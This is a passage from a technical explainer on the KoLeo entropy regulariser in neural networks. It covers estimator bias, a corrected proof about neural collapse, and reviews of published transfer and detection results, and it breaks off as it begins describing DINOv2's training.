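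Normalisation, however, prevents the cloud from changing size, so training can lower the loss only by changing the cloud's shape, and the bias does depend on shape. In the earlier example of a 20-dimensional Gaussian in 512 coordinates, the other 492 directions contain noise of standard deviation 0.01. Doubling that noise raises the true entropy by 341 nats, because 492 directions each become twice as wide. The estimate rises by only about 6 nats, because the noise barely affects the distance between neighbours. The loss therefore misses nearly all of the entropy gained by widening those directions.

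In the extreme case, the vectors lie exactly in a subspace. Every difference x_i − x_j then lies in that subspace too, so the KoLeo loss pushes the vectors only within it. (The vectors may still leave it, because a change in the network's weights doesn't move each vector exactly along its own push.) A loss with the gradient of the true entropy would push hardest along the directions in which the vectors spread least. The estimator's bias therefore matters most for dimensional collapse, and much less for the spread within directions that the network already uses.

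In a few dimensions, the estimator works well as an objective. Vetter and colleagues maximised the full estimate, computed from 512 samples at a time, while keeping the simulated data close to the observations. For a simulator with four parameters, adding the entropy term raised the entropy of the parameters they found from 1.59 to 3.75 nats. With or without the term, a classifier trained to tell the simulated data from the real observations was right 51% of the time, barely better than guessing. For a simulator with five parameters, entropy rose from 7.23 to 9.81 nats and the classifier's accuracy stayed at 53%. The weight on the entropy term mattered only above a critical value, beyond which the simulations quickly stopped matching the data. The paper also includes one test with 25 parameters, still far fewer than the hundreds of coordinates in a typical network layer.

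## Why should an entropy term keep class clusters from collapsing?

The KoLeo loss can affect classes even though it ignores labels. Harun and colleagues argue that cross-entropy training favours tight classes, and that the entropy of a layer falls to minus infinity as its classes shrink to points. A training loss that includes −αH, where H is the entropy, would then grow without bound as the classes approached complete collapse, which would prevent them from reaching it. The conclusion holds, but the published proof needs a correction. The protection also depends on how often two examples of the same class appear in the same batch.

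### What cross-entropy gains from tight classes

The last layer of a classifier gives each class a score, which is a weighted sum of the representation's coordinates plus a constant. Cross-entropy is a convex function of these scores, so the loss at the average of several points is never higher than the average loss at those points. Moving every representation of a class to the class mean, with the weights unchanged, would therefore lower the training loss or leave it the same. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) cites a stronger result, that neural collapse characterises the global minima of cross-entropy when all classes have the same number of examples.

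However, scatter does not change the cross-entropy in directions that do not affect the differences between scores. With K classes, at most K − 1 directions affect these differences, so 100 classes in a 512-dimensional space leave at least 413 directions that do not.

Trained networks often stop well short of collapse. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that in the experiments of Papyan and colleagues, within-class variation was about 10⁻⁴ of between-class variation on handwritten digits but exceeded it on a subset of ImageNet. Harun and colleagues use label smoothing, which lowers the target probability of the correct class a little below 100%, to strengthen collapse in the layers just before the classifier. They apply the entropy term to the encoder further back, but label smoothing can affect the encoder too. *MaxSup* (2025) reports that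 it reduced within-class variation in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and that it raised accuracy on ImageNet but lowered it on CIFAR-10 in linear evaluation. The entropy term therefore has to counteract label smoothing, which is part of the same training recipe.

### How much entropy separate classes can add

Let Z be the representation and Y the label. If class k has share π_k of the examples and density p_k, the density of the whole layer is the mixture p = Σ π_k p_k. Lee (2026), in *On the Entropy of General Mixture Distributions*, splits its entropy exactly:

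h(Z) = h(Z | Y) + I(Z; Y).

The first term is the average entropy within a class, and the second is the information that the representation carries about the label. An identity in *The Differential Entropy of Mixtures* (2018) implies that this information equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from each class density to the mixture. That gives a short proof of an upper limit. The mixture density is at least π_k p_k everywhere, so log(p_k/p) is at most log(1/π_k). Averaging over the classes gives

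I(Z; Y) ≤ H(Y) ≤ log K,

where H(Y) is the ordinary entropy of the label. Lee shows that I(Z; Y) reaches H(Y) exactly when the representation determines the label with certainty.

The two narrow spikes at +1 and −1 from the first section illustrate the formula. Each has an entropy of −3.19 nats, and the choice between them adds log 2 = 0.69, for a total of −2.49. Moving the spikes farther apart would not increase the entropy, because they already have no overlap.

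With 100 classes, separation between classes can add at most ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats to the entropy. In 512 dimensions, shrinking every class by 0.9% in every direction removes about the same amount. Nearly all the entropy of a wide layer must therefore come from spread within classes.

El-Nouby, Neverova and colleagues (2021), in *Training Vision Transformers for Image Retrieval*, used the same identity, written as I(Z; Y) = H(Z) − H(Z | Y), to motivate adding the KoLeo loss to a contrastive loss with labels. In their account, pulling together images of one category lowers H(Z | Y), pushing apart images of different categories raises H(Z), and the KoLeo term raises H(Z) further. But I(Z; Y) cannot exceed log K, so once the categories are fully separate, any further rise in H(Z) must raise H(Z | Y) by the same amount. The KoLeo term then opposes the contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same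 category together.

Their results show that too strong a push can hurt retrieval. They trained an image network on a set of product photographs and measured how often the closest match to a query belonged to the right category. With their default settings, the KoLeo term raised this rate from 83.0% to 84.0%. They then changed the contrastive loss so that it pushed apart images of different categories only when their cosine similarity was above 0.9. A KoLeo weight of 0.3 raised the rate from 82.6% to 84.4%, but a weight of 1.0 cut it to 41.5%. A plausible reason is that the KoLeo term pushes images of the same category apart as readily as any others, while the weakened contrastive loss did little to keep the categories separate.

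### Repairing the proof

Harun and colleagues bound the mixture entropy by the average class entropy plus a constant. They attribute the constant to overlap between the classes, but Lee's decomposition shows that it is H(Y) and that overlap only lowers the total. Their argument fails at the claim that the class entropies go to minus infinity.

The formal version of their proposition assumes that each class density converges weakly to a point, meaning that the average of any bounded continuous function approaches its value at that point. In unbounded space, this condition can hold even while a shrinking share of the probability moves far away. *Convergence of Differential Entropies—II* (Godavarti, 2026) gives an example in which a probability of 1/n is spread at density e^(−n) over a very long interval. This part adds exactly 1 nat to the entropy for every n.

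The proposition fails when a small part of the probability is spread thinly enough. For example, a distribution can have probability 1/n spread at density e^(−n²) and the rest spread evenly between 0 and 1/n. As n grows, this distribution converges weakly to a point mass at 0, but its entropy rises because the thin part adds n nats while the concentrated part subtracts only about log n. At n = 100 the entropy is about 95 nats.

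A very low entropy also does not prove that classes have collapsed. In *On Convergence Properties of Shannon Entropy*, Piera and Parada (2007) place n intervals of width 1/n³ evenly between 0 and 1 and spread the probability equally over them. As n grows, the distribution converges weakly to the uniform one, which has entropy 0, but its own entropy is −2 log n, which falls without limit.

The repair is to use the definition of collapse that Harun and colleagues give in their main text, where the trace of each class's covariance matrix goes to zero. A distant sliver of probability would make the trace enormous, so this condition rules it out. For a given covariance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, a fact that *Guaranteed bounds on the Kullback-Leibler divergence of univariate mixtures* (2016) uses to bound the entropy of mixtures in any dimension. Hence, for class k with covariance Σ_k,

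h(Z | Y = k) ≤ ½ log((2πe)^d det Σ_k) ≤ (d/2) log(2πe · tr Σ_k / d).

The second inequality holds because the geometric mean of the variances never exceeds their ordinary mean. Averaging over the classes and adding the label's share gives

h(Z) ≤ log K + (d/2) log(2πe · tr Σ_W / d),

where Σ_W is the within-class covariance. The right side goes to minus infinity as tr Σ_W goes to zero, which proves the proposition. (On the unit sphere, where the loss operates, the original wording is also safe. The sphere has a finite area, so a vanishing share of the probability can add only a vanishing amount of entropy.)

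Solving the inequality for the trace gives the least within-class spread that a given entropy allows:

tr Σ_W ≥ (d / 2πe) · exp(2(h(Z) − log K) / d).

For example, if a layer with 512 coordinates and 100 classes has the same entropy as a standard Gaussian, 726 nats, its total within-class variance must be at least 503, compared with a total variance of 512 for the Gaussian.

### Spread that the classifier ignores

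A large trace does not guarantee a large NC1, because NC1 measures spread only in the directions in which the class means differ. Suppose that the classes have no spread in those 99 directions and scatter widely in the other 413. Then NC1 is zero and the true entropy is minus infinity, so an exact −αH penalty would prevent this arrangement. The KoLeo loss would not, because examples of one class still lie far apart. Nor would cross-entropy, if the classifier's weights lie along the 99 directions. The proof about entropy therefore does not show that the KoLeo loss keeps NC1 above zero, although the loss did raise NC1 in the experiments of Harun and colleagues.

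The KoLeo loss does prevent the trace from vanishing, and the proof needs no entropy. If an example has a classmate in the batch, meaning another example of its class, its nearest neighbour is no farther away than that classmate. The average squared distance between two random members of class k is 2 · tr Σ_k. With equally frequent classes, the average of −log ρ over examples with a classmate is therefore at least

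−½ log(2 · tr Σ_W),

where ρ is the distance to the nearest neighbour. This grows without limit as the trace goes to zero. Unlike the argument from entropy, it works even if the representations lie on a thin surface and have no density in the full space.

An infinite penalty at complete collapse does not determine how strongly the term affects networks that are far from it, so the size of the penalty matters too. Harun and colleagues gave the KoLeo loss a weight α of 0.05. Because that loss omits the factor d, this corresponds to about 0.0001 per nat of entropy in a layer with 512 coordinates. If every example has a classmate as its nearest neighbour, making all classes ten times tighter adds 0.05 · log 10, or 0.115, to the total loss. A network that already gives the correct label a probability of 90% can lower ordinary cross-entropy by at most 0.105. Shrinking its classes tenfold would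 therefore raise the total loss, so the term can discourage further tightening long before the classes approach a point.

### Classmates in the batch

The KoLeo loss can detect a tight class only if the batch contains at least two of its members. With K equally common classes and a random batch of N examples, the chance that a given example has a classmate is

1 − (1 − 1/K)^(N−1).

When classes are already tight, making them ten times tighter adds log 10 to a point's term in the loss if the point has a classmate, and nothing if it has none. The average penalty for collapse is therefore multiplied by the chance of having a classmate, as the last column shows for α = 0.05.

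| Batch size N | Classes K | Chance of a classmate | Added loss if classes shrink tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100 | 99% | 0.114 |
| 256 | 100 | 92% | 0.106 |
| 512 | 1,000 | 40% | 0.046 |
| 64 | 1,000 | 6% | 0.007 |
| 16 | 1,000 | 1.5% | 0.002 |

Harun and colleagues trained on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with batches of 512 for their convolutional networks, which is the favourable case in the first row. The same recipe on all 1,000 ImageNet classes would lose more than half of the penalty. A 99% chance that a vector has another of its class in the batch would then require a batch of about 4,600, or about 4.6 examples per class. N is the number of vectors the program searches, which may be far smaller than the training batch.

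When no two examples in a group share a class, full collapse brings the loss close to its minimum. Suppose that 1,000 classes have shrunk to 1,000 equally spaced points on the unit sphere. In a group of 16 images from 16 different classes, every distance is about 1.415 and the loss is −0.347, compared with a minimum of −0.379. About 89% of random groups of 16 contain no repeated class. In those groups the loss only pushes different classes apart, towards equal spacing, which is the second property of neural collapse.

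El-Nouby and colleagues describe the KoLeo term as increasing the distance between images of the same category and between similar images of different categories. They used batches of 64, and their product dataset has 11,318 training categories. If they drew the images at random, an image had a 0.6% chance of sharing a batch with another from its category, so the term would almost always separate images of different categories.

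### Balanced batches and per-class terms

The simplest remedy is to put several images of each sampled class in a batch. This is already common in image retrieval, because a supervised contrastive loss needs at least two images of a class to form a pair. *All You Need to Know About Training Image Retrieval Models* (2025) describes batches of 256 with four images from each of 64 classes. Each image then shares the batch with three others of its class, however many classes the dataset has. Harun and colleagues describe no such sampling, and with 100 classes they had little need for it.

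Another option is to compare each vector with stored information about the whole dataset. *Dataset-Level Regularization for Joint-Embedding Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) tested this with SIGReg, a regulariser for label-free training that pushes the distribution of the representations towards a Gaussian. At small batch sizes, the dataset-level version raised linear-evaluation accuracy on natural images by an average of 12.89 percentage points over the ordinary one. SIGReg does not use nearest neighbours, so the result supports the idea only indirectly. For the KoLeo loss, storing 4,600 past representations would give the 99% chance above, although they would be out of date because the network changes during training.

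A per-class term would search for each vector's nearest neighbour only within its own class. It would then target h(Z | Y), the part of the entropy that disappears in class collapse, and leave the distance between classes to the classification loss. *Generalizing and Decoupling Neural Collapse via Hyperspherical Uniformity Gap* (2023) also uses separate terms for the spread between and within classes, but its loss concentrates each class around its centre while spreading the centres over the sphere.

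A per-class term still needs enough examples in each class. Clusters have the same requirement in *LocaLeJEPA* (2026), a label-free method that groups the vectors of a batch into clusters, regularises each one separately and discards any with fewer than four members. Requesting 32 clusters from a batch of 64 leaves an average of two vectors per cluster, so few clusters contribute to the loss. When the regularisation was weak, accuracy fell sharply as the requested number of clusters rose. A random batch of 512 from 1,000 classes has an average of about half an example per class, so a per-class term would also need balanced batches.

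Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Balanced*, tried adding a per-class term to supervised contrastive learning. The term pulls each image's representation towards that of a distorted copy and pushes it away from those of other images in its class. A weight between 0 and 1 sets the term's share of the training objective, and the rest goes to the ordinary supervised loss, which by itself favours complete class collapse. For two classes, they proved that a partly spread arrangement beats both full collapse and a uniform scatter when the weight lies between 2/3 and an upper limit that depends on the settings. In their measurements, classes stayed collapsed at low weights, spread out within a small range of weights and mixed together at high weights.

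The KoLeo loss should not have such a lower threshold on its weight. Near collapse, the push in the method of Chen and colleagues and the pull of the supervised loss both weaken in proportion to the distance between examples of the same class, so a push with a small weight never overcomes the pull. The KoLeo push grows as that distance shrinks, so any positive weight prevents exact collapse, provided that some batches contain at least two examples of the same class.

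Chen and colleagues also raise an objection that applies to every loss of this kind. Swapping the positions of two images within a class does not change their spread term, the KoLeo loss or entropy itself, so a network could satisfy all three by scattering the images of a class at random. In one of their examples, two arrangements both have spread but differ by 35.4 percentage points in how well the representations transfer to finer categories within each class.

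They therefore add a network that must reconstruct the image from its representation, which forces the spread to carry information about the image. Together, the two additions raised accuracy on the finer categories by an average of 11.1 points over ordinary supervised contrastive learning across five datasets. Distorted copies also help, because images that look alike after distortion then tend to stay close together.

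Adding a label-free loss uses the same idea. *On the Effectiveness of Supervision in Asymmetric Non-Contrastive Learning* (2024) proves that within-class variance is proportional to the weight on the label-free loss. In a small test with equal weights on the supervised and label-free losses, the classes stayed well separated and kept some internal spread. But *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) proves that the sum of the within-class and between-class variances has an upper bound, so beyond some point a class can spread further only if the classes move closer together.

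## Do classifiers trained with an entropy term learn more useful features?

In the most direct test, Harun and colleagues trained VGG17, a convolutional image classifier, with and without the KoLeo loss. The loss lowered its average error on new tasks from 44.56% to 41.85%. The gain is small compared with the effect of other choices in the same recipe, and more than half of it comes from a single dataset of flowers.

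### One network, two jobs

Harun and colleagues wanted a classifier that could handle images from outside its training classes in two tasks. In transfer, a user freezes the network and trains a small classifier on its representations to recognise new classes. In detection, the network has to identify images that belong to none of its training classes. They argue that these tasks conflict. Clustering each class's representations tightly leaves empty space in which an unfamiliar image stands out, but it discards differences between images of the same class that a new task may depend on.

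They therefore used different layers for transfer and detection. They applied the KoLeo loss, with a weight α of 0.05, to the encoder, which makes up most of the network, and used the encoder's representations for transfer. A two-layer projector follows the encoder. They set its weights to a simplex pattern before training and then froze them. The class means form the same pattern in neural collapse, so the projector should encourage the collapse that the KoLeo loss counteracts in the encoder. The projector's output, scaled to length one, feeds the final classifier, whose scores they used for detection.

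The networks trained for 100 passes through the 126,689 training images of ImageNet-100. The convolutional networks used batches of 512. The tests used eight other datasets, which contain flowers, birds (CUB-200), aircraft, pets, two general collections of small images (CIFAR-100 and STL-10), objects chosen to fall outside ImageNet's classes (NINCO), and artistic renditions of ImageNet classes (ImageNet-R).

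The transfer error is the encoder's average error in linear evaluation on the eight new datasets. For detection, Harun and colleagues set a confidence threshold at which the network accepts 95% of familiar test images. The detection error is the share of images from the other datasets that it also accepts.

They published results for many variants of the VGG17 recipe. In the table, each row below the first changes one element of the full method.

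| Variant | Encoder NC1 | Transfer error | Projector NC1 | Detection error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, α = 0.05 | 2.18 | 41.85% | 0.39 | 65.10% |
| No entropy term, α = 0 | 1.31 | 44.56% | 0.26 | 67.46% |
| Stronger entropy term, α = 0.1 | 2.86 | 42.62% | 0.43 | 65.87% |
| Batch normalisation | 1.40 | 51.96% | 0.37 | 69.47% |
| Trainable projector | 13.95 | 39.38% | 0.50 | 74.00% |
| One-layer projector | 1.67 | 45.37% | 0.38 | 87.37% |
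| Wider projector | 2.34 | 43.33% | 0.32 | 69.73% |
| Frozen final classifier | 3.79 | 57.42% | 0.09 | 69.49% |
| Squared error instead of cross-entropy | 2.27 | 59.56% | 0.47 | 71.84% |

### What the entropy term changed

The entropy term made the encoder's features less tightly clustered within each class, as the theory predicts. NC1 rose from 1.31 to 2.18 at α = 0.05 and to 2.86 at α = 0.1. Transfer error fell at first but rose again between α = 0.05 and α = 0.1. The results on individual datasets are also uneven.

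| Test dataset | α = 0 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 37.06% | 25.10% | 27.84% |
| CIFAR-100 | 49.26% | 47.24% | 48.61% |
| ImageNet-R | 73.52% | 71.52% | 73.05% |
| Aircraft | 69.58% | 67.81% | 70.21% |
| STL-10 | 15.00% | 13.55% | 13.83% |
| NINCO | 25.51% | 24.32% | 22.62% |
| Pets | 22.24% | 21.56% | 22.87% |
| CUB-200 | 64.31% | 63.67% | 61.91% |

At α = 0.05 the error fell on all eight datasets, but 55% of the total gain came from Flowers. Without Flowers, the average improvement is 1.4 points instead of 2.7. At α = 0.1, the error on two datasets was slightly higher than with no entropy term.

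Harun and colleagues report one number per network, with no repeated runs or error bars, but we can estimate some of the uncertainty from the test set sizes. The Flowers percentages are all multiples of 1/1,020, so the test set evidently held 1,020 images. Sampling those images would give the difference a standard error of at most about 2 points, which cannot explain a 12-point drop. On NINCO, however, the gain of 1.19 points is 14 images out of 1,176.

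The effect of chance in training is harder to judge, because the eight results for each setting come from one network and a lucky random start could have improved all of them. Harun and colleagues also report the lowest error that each linear classifier reached on the test images, which makes every network look slightly better than it is.

On ImageNet-100 itself, the whole network's error fell from 13.46% to 12.62% with the entropy term, a difference of 42 images out of 5,000. The encoder alone became slightly worse at the original task, with its error rising from 15.24% to 15.52%, and to 16.12% at the higher weight. All the cross-entropy networks used label smoothing, with or without the entropy term, so the experiment doesn't show what the term would add to plain cross-entropy.

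### Larger effects in the same recipe

Replacing batch normalisation lowered the transfer error by 10.1 points, almost four times as much as the entropy term did. Batch normalisation relies on statistics from the training data, which fit poorly when the new images look different. Harun and colleagues instead used group normalisation, which computes its statistics within each image, and also standardised the network's weights.

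The entropy term and the frozen projector may not have improved transfer when combined with batch normalisation. The variant with all three had a transfer error of 51.96%, while a plain VGG17 with neither the term nor the projector had 49.54%. If the plain network also used batch normalisation, as VGG networks of this kind usually do, then the two additions made transfer worse, and the full method's advantage over the plain network comes from its new normalisation.

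Results for the other architectures support the same conclusion. For ResNet18, the full method cut the transfer error from 49.42% to 47.72%, and nearly three quarters of that gain came from Flowers. The error on CIFAR-100 rose by almost 4 percentage points.

For ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, the transfer error hardly changed, from 52.68% to 52.63%, falling on five datasets and rising on three. The standard vision transformer has no batch normalisation to replace, so this comparison comes closer to testing the entropy term and the projector alone. The encoder's classes became much looser, with NC1 rising from 2.47 in the plain network to 5.77, but its features were no more useful for new tasks.

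A projector with trainable weights gave the best transfer of any VGG17 variant, at 39.38%. Its encoder was also by far the least collapsed, with an NC1 of 13.95, but the encoder's error on ImageNet-100 rose from 15.52% to 23.64%. Harun and colleagues preferred the frozen projector because it improved detection by 8.9 points and classification on ImageNet-100 by 2.5 points.

### How well NC1 predicts transfer

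The nine VGG17 variants give little evidence that looser classes, indicated by a higher NC1, cause better transfer. The rank correlation between NC1 and transfer error is only −0.28, too weak to distinguish from zero with so few networks. The variant without the entropy term and the one with batch normalisation have almost the same NC1, yet their transfer errors differ by 7.4 percentage points. Freezing the final classifier raised NC1 to 3.79 and the transfer error to 57.42%.

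Harun and colleagues base their case partly on comparisons between the layers of one network, VGG17. A layer's estimated entropy had a correlation of 0.88 with its NC1, so layers with higher entropy tended to have looser classes. Layers with a higher NC1 also tended to have lower transfer error (correlation −0.60) and higher detection error (0.77). These correlations mix the effect of spread with that of depth. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges and have not yet sorted images into classes, so they have a high NC1 whether or not spread is useful. The comparisons between different values of α are better evidence that entropy affects NC1, because they change the loss but keep the architecture fixed.

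### Ten classes and heavier weights

The entropy term had a much larger effect on networks trained with only ten ImageNet classes (ImageNet-10). Harun and colleagues trained these VGG17 networks without a projector and varied α over a wider range.

| α | Error on ImageNet-10 | Average transfer error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.20% | 77.78% |
| 0.1 | 9.80% | 68.87% |
| 0.2 | 10.20% | 67.94% |
| 0.6 | 12.00% | 65.15% |
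| 1.0 | 12.80% | 64.96% |

Setting α = 0.1 gave most of the benefit, lowering the transfer error by 8.9 points and raising the error on the original task by 0.6. Increasing α to 1.0 lowered the transfer error by another 3.9 points but raised the ImageNet-10 error by 3. This sweep is the clearest evidence that the term can improve transfer, because the transfer error falls at every step. Flowers again mattered less, accounting for about a fifth of the gain.

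This setting favours the entropy term. A network that has to separate only ten classes can discard almost everything else about an image, which leaves more for the term to preserve, and a random batch of 512 would contain about 50 images of each class. But even the best of these networks transferred far worse than the network trained on ImageNet-100 without an entropy term, which had an error of 44.56%, so more varied training data helped transfer more than the entropy term did.

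Harun and colleagues also report that the effective rank of the representations rose from 2,212 at α = 0 to 4,815 at α = 1. Effective rank estimates how many directions the representations use, so it cannot exceed their number of coordinates. Every reported rank is higher than both the 512 coordinates per image position in VGG17's last encoder layer and the 2,048 coordinates after the pooling that the linear classifiers used. Flattening the whole feature map without pooling would allow ranks this high.

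That would not resolve a second discrepancy. For another ImageNet-10 comparison, they write that the rank without the entropy term ended as low as ten, the number of classes. The direction of the change may well be right, but the values can't be used to judge how much of the space the network fills.

### Do tight classes hurt transfer?

The broader claim that tight classes reduce transfer has better support than the entropy term does. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet with nine different losses and regularisers, eight times each. They measured class separation as

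R² = 1 − (average distance within classes) / (average distance overall),

using the cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. A value of 1 means complete class collapse. Plain cross-entropy had the lowest separation, 0.349, and the lowest ImageNet accuracy, 77.0%. It nonetheless gave the best frozen features for most of the eight transfer datasets. Squared error had the highest separation, 0.845. On a dataset of car models, a linear classifier reached 60.3% accuracy with the cross-entropy features and 15.3% with the squared-error ones. Across the nine losses, the rank correlation between separation and transfer accuracy was −0.93.

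Switching losses changes many things at once, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied only the temperature in cosine softmax. This loss computes class scores from angles and divides them by the temperature. Higher temperatures produced tighter classes.

| Temperature | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation R² | Cars accuracy | Flowers accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9% | 0.236 | 62.9% | 93.6% |
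| 0.02 | 77.0% | 0.358 | 58.5% | 91.2% |
| 0.04 | 77.6% | 0.562 | 45.1% | 82.2% |
| 0.08 | 77.6% | 0.770 | 25.7% | 63.2% |

Between 0.04 and 0.08, accuracy on ImageNet did not change, while accuracy on both Cars and Flowers fell by 19 points. A network can therefore keep tightening its classes long after this stops helping with the original task. The large drop on Flowers also suggests that this dataset is unusually sensitive to class tightness, which may be why it contributed most to the gains Harun and colleagues reported.

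Tightness was probably not the only cause, because some of the losses also produced much sparser representations. With plain cross-entropy, 92.8% of the numbers in a representation were non-zero, compared with less than 25% for cosine softmax and squared error.

The disadvantage almost vanished when Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on each new dataset. Accuracy on Cars was then 91.3% after pretraining with cross-entropy and 91.4% after pretraining with squared error. The choice of loss had mainly affected the last third of the network, which fine-tuning changes substantially anyway. Harun and colleagues tested only frozen encoders, so a user who plans to fine-tune the whole network may gain little from an entropy term in pretraining.

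A spread term might still help during that further training. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) adds a geometric penalty when it adapts a pretrained network to a new task. Training was stable with the penalty, but without it accuracy on held-out data rose and then declined, which the paper attributes to collapse. One part of the penalty keeps the class centres from converging, so the result concerns separation between classes at least as much as spread within them.

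### How much spread is best?

Supervised contrastive learning lets researchers mix in a label-free loss in any proportion, which gives them finer control than most classifiers do. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* varied the share of that loss when training ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100, then tested the frozen encoder on eleven other datasets.

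| Share of label-free loss | Within-class variance | Average transfer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.014 | 68.00% |
| 0.2 | 0.021 | 68.16% |
| 0.4 | 0.078 | 68.42% |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 69.06% |
| 0.6 | 0.192 | 68.72% |
| 0.8 | 0.325 | 68.36% |
| 1.0 | 0.830 | 63.06% |

Accuracy was highest at a moderate spread, but only about one point higher than at near-complete collapse. Removing the labels lowered accuracy by six points. The accuracies have no error ranges, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain. The variances were measured on the output of a projector that was discarded for the tests, and the encoder before it may have kept more spread.

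The best share for the label-free loss depended on the new task. On a food dataset, accuracy rose from 57.98% with no label-free loss to 62.72% at a share of 0.8. On a dataset of dog breeds, accuracy peaked at 62.78% at a share of 0.5 and fell to 46.19% without labels. ImageNet-100 contains many dog breeds, so a model trained on its labels learns distinctions that the dog-breed task needs.

The same paper derives a threshold for the share of label-free loss, below which complete collapse gives the lowest loss. The threshold depends on the loss's temperature, which controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar pairs. With ten classes and many images of each, the threshold is 0.549 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.804 at 0.9. For 100 classes at the experiment's temperature of 0.1, and assuming five images per class in a batch, the formula gives about 0.20. This fits the measurements,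 in which the variance barely rose until the share reached 0.2 and then grew quickly.

The paper also warns that minimising only the per-class spread term of Chen and colleagues can leave images of the same class farther apart than images of different classes. Chen and colleagues never used the term alone, however. Over three datasets, their full method raised accuracy by 4.7 points on the subgroup of images that a classifier handles worst.

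The closest thing to an independent test of the KoLeo loss itself is *Torus Embeddings* (Stowell, 2026). Stowell trained networks with supervised contrastive learning on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and compared the unit sphere with a torus, where every coordinate is an angle that wraps around. He or she measured how often an image's nearest neighbour belonged to the same class. On CIFAR-10 most settings did equally well. On CIFAR-100 the best KoLeo weight varied with both the number of dimensions and the type of space, and the strongest weight spread the points very evenly but competed with classification. A single recommended weight, such as 0.05, is therefore unlikely to carry over from one network to another.

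Stowell also found that, at low dimension, strong KoLeo weights often produced extremely large gradients because some neighbours were very close together. This could make training diverge, and capping the size of the gradient helped. In one of the two torus versions, however, the KoLeo loss helped to prevent divergence.

Stowell's measure of spread, one minus the length of the average vector, does not detect class collapse. A hundred classes that had each shrunk to a point would still score the maximum of 1 if the vectors averaged to zero. The study therefore shows that the loss can affect classification, but not that it does so by spreading out the examples within each class. Its tests also used the same classes as training, so they did not measure transfer to new ones.

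### When new classes resemble the old ones

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that neural collapse helps a network learn new classes from a few examples. They measure collapse for a pair of classes as

V = (Var₁ + Var₂) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²),

where Var is the average squared distance of a class's representations from their mean μ. For the two classes at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in the first section, V equals σ²/2, the same as NC1. Unlike NC1, however, V counts spread in every direction.

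Their argument has two steps. Suppose the new classes come from the same distribution of classes as the training classes. If V is small on many training classes, with many images of each, it should then also be small on new ones. A small V in turn makes classification easy. For k new classes with n labelled examples each, assigning every image to the nearest class average gives an expected error of at most

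16 (k − 1) · V · (1 + 1/n).

With five classes and five examples of each, the bound is 76.8 · V, so it is informative only when V is below about 0.013. If the classes are spherical in 512 dimensions, the bound improves to about 13 · V.

Galanti and colleagues trained networks on between 5 and 60 classes and tested them on random five-class tasks with new classes, averaging over 20 random starts. Collapse also appeared on the new classes, though usually much more weakly, and was associated with higher accuracy. Their simple method was competitive with specialised ones on tasks with one example per class. With five examples per class on Mini-ImageNet, a standard benchmark, its best version reached 74.74% accuracy, compared with 82.14% for the strongest competitor.

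Training on more classes made the clusters for those classes looser, but it made the clusters for new classes tighter and improved accuracy on them. A low V is therefore useful when it holds for the classes the user wants to recognise, and tight clusters for the training classes do not guarantee this.

This removes much of the apparent conflict with Kornblith and colleagues, whose test datasets mostly contained unfamiliar kinds of object. They too found that tight classes helped when the test classes overlapped with the training classes. Networks with tighter classes did better when a new linear classifier was trained on 40,000 images to recognise ImageNet's own 1,000 classes. On Pets, where 25 of the 37 breeds are ImageNet classes, slightly tighter representations also did slightly better. *Neural Collapse* (2022), a review, also says that the result of Galanti and colleagues depends on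 the assumption that old and new classes come from the same distribution.

The evidence on learning from a few examples is mixed, even on similar benchmarks. Kornblith and colleagues cite one study in which greater class separation improved accuracy and another in which a change to the loss improved accuracy while reducing separation.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

Harun and colleagues found that, in each of their networks, the collapsed projector detected unfamiliar images better than the less collapsed encoder. The detection error was 65.10% for VGG17's projector and 87.62% for its encoder. The projector's error was also lower by 16 points in ResNet18 and 8 points in ViT-Tiny. Detection was still poor, as the best VGG17 projector misclassified about two thirds of unfamiliar images as familiar, including 99% of the aircraft.

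Collapse alone does not explain the projector's advantage. The projectors with one and two layers had almost the same NC1 (0.38 and 0.39), but their detection errors were 87.37% and 65.10%. Freezing the final classifier produced the tightest projector, with an NC1 of 0.09, but its detection error was 4 points worse than the full method's. The entropy term loosened the projector's classes slightly, raising NC1 from 0.26 to 0.39, and detection improved. Across the nine variants, the rank correlation between the projector's NC1 and the detection error was 0.22.

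*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) links dimensional collapse to worse detection of unfamiliar images in networks trained on images from a single domain, where supervised training causes particularly severe collapse. A network that keeps only the directions separating its own classes may represent an unfamiliar image almost the same way as a familiar one, because it has lost the features that would distinguish them.

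The two papers cite the same 2023 study by Haas, Yolland and Rabus for opposite conclusions. According to Harun and colleagues, the study found that scaling representations to length one strengthens collapse and so improves detection. *Beyond the Class Subspace* describes the scaling as a partial remedy for the harm that collapse does. The study's title, which links neural collapse with improved detection, favours the first reading.

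A network can form tight clusters without losing directions, or the reverse. Its classes can form small, well-separated balls that still extend in every direction, or flat discs that spread widely in some directions and not at all in others. NC1 ignores directions that do not separate the class means, so it does not measure whether a network has kept the directions that detection may need.

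## What does the term add when a model trains without labels?

Labels protect a classifier from complete collapse, because a network that gives every image the same vector cannot predict different classes. A model that trains without labels needs another safeguard. DINOv2, the self-supervised image model that brought the KoLeo loss into wide use, balances its training targets to guard against collapse. The KoLeo loss spreads the vectors further apart, which helps most when users search for similar images.

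### Student, teacher and prototypes

DINOv2 learns by self-distillation, in which a network trains to match a slowly changing copy of itself. Scardecchia (2025), in *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images*, traces the method back to the DINO model of 2021. One training step works as follows:

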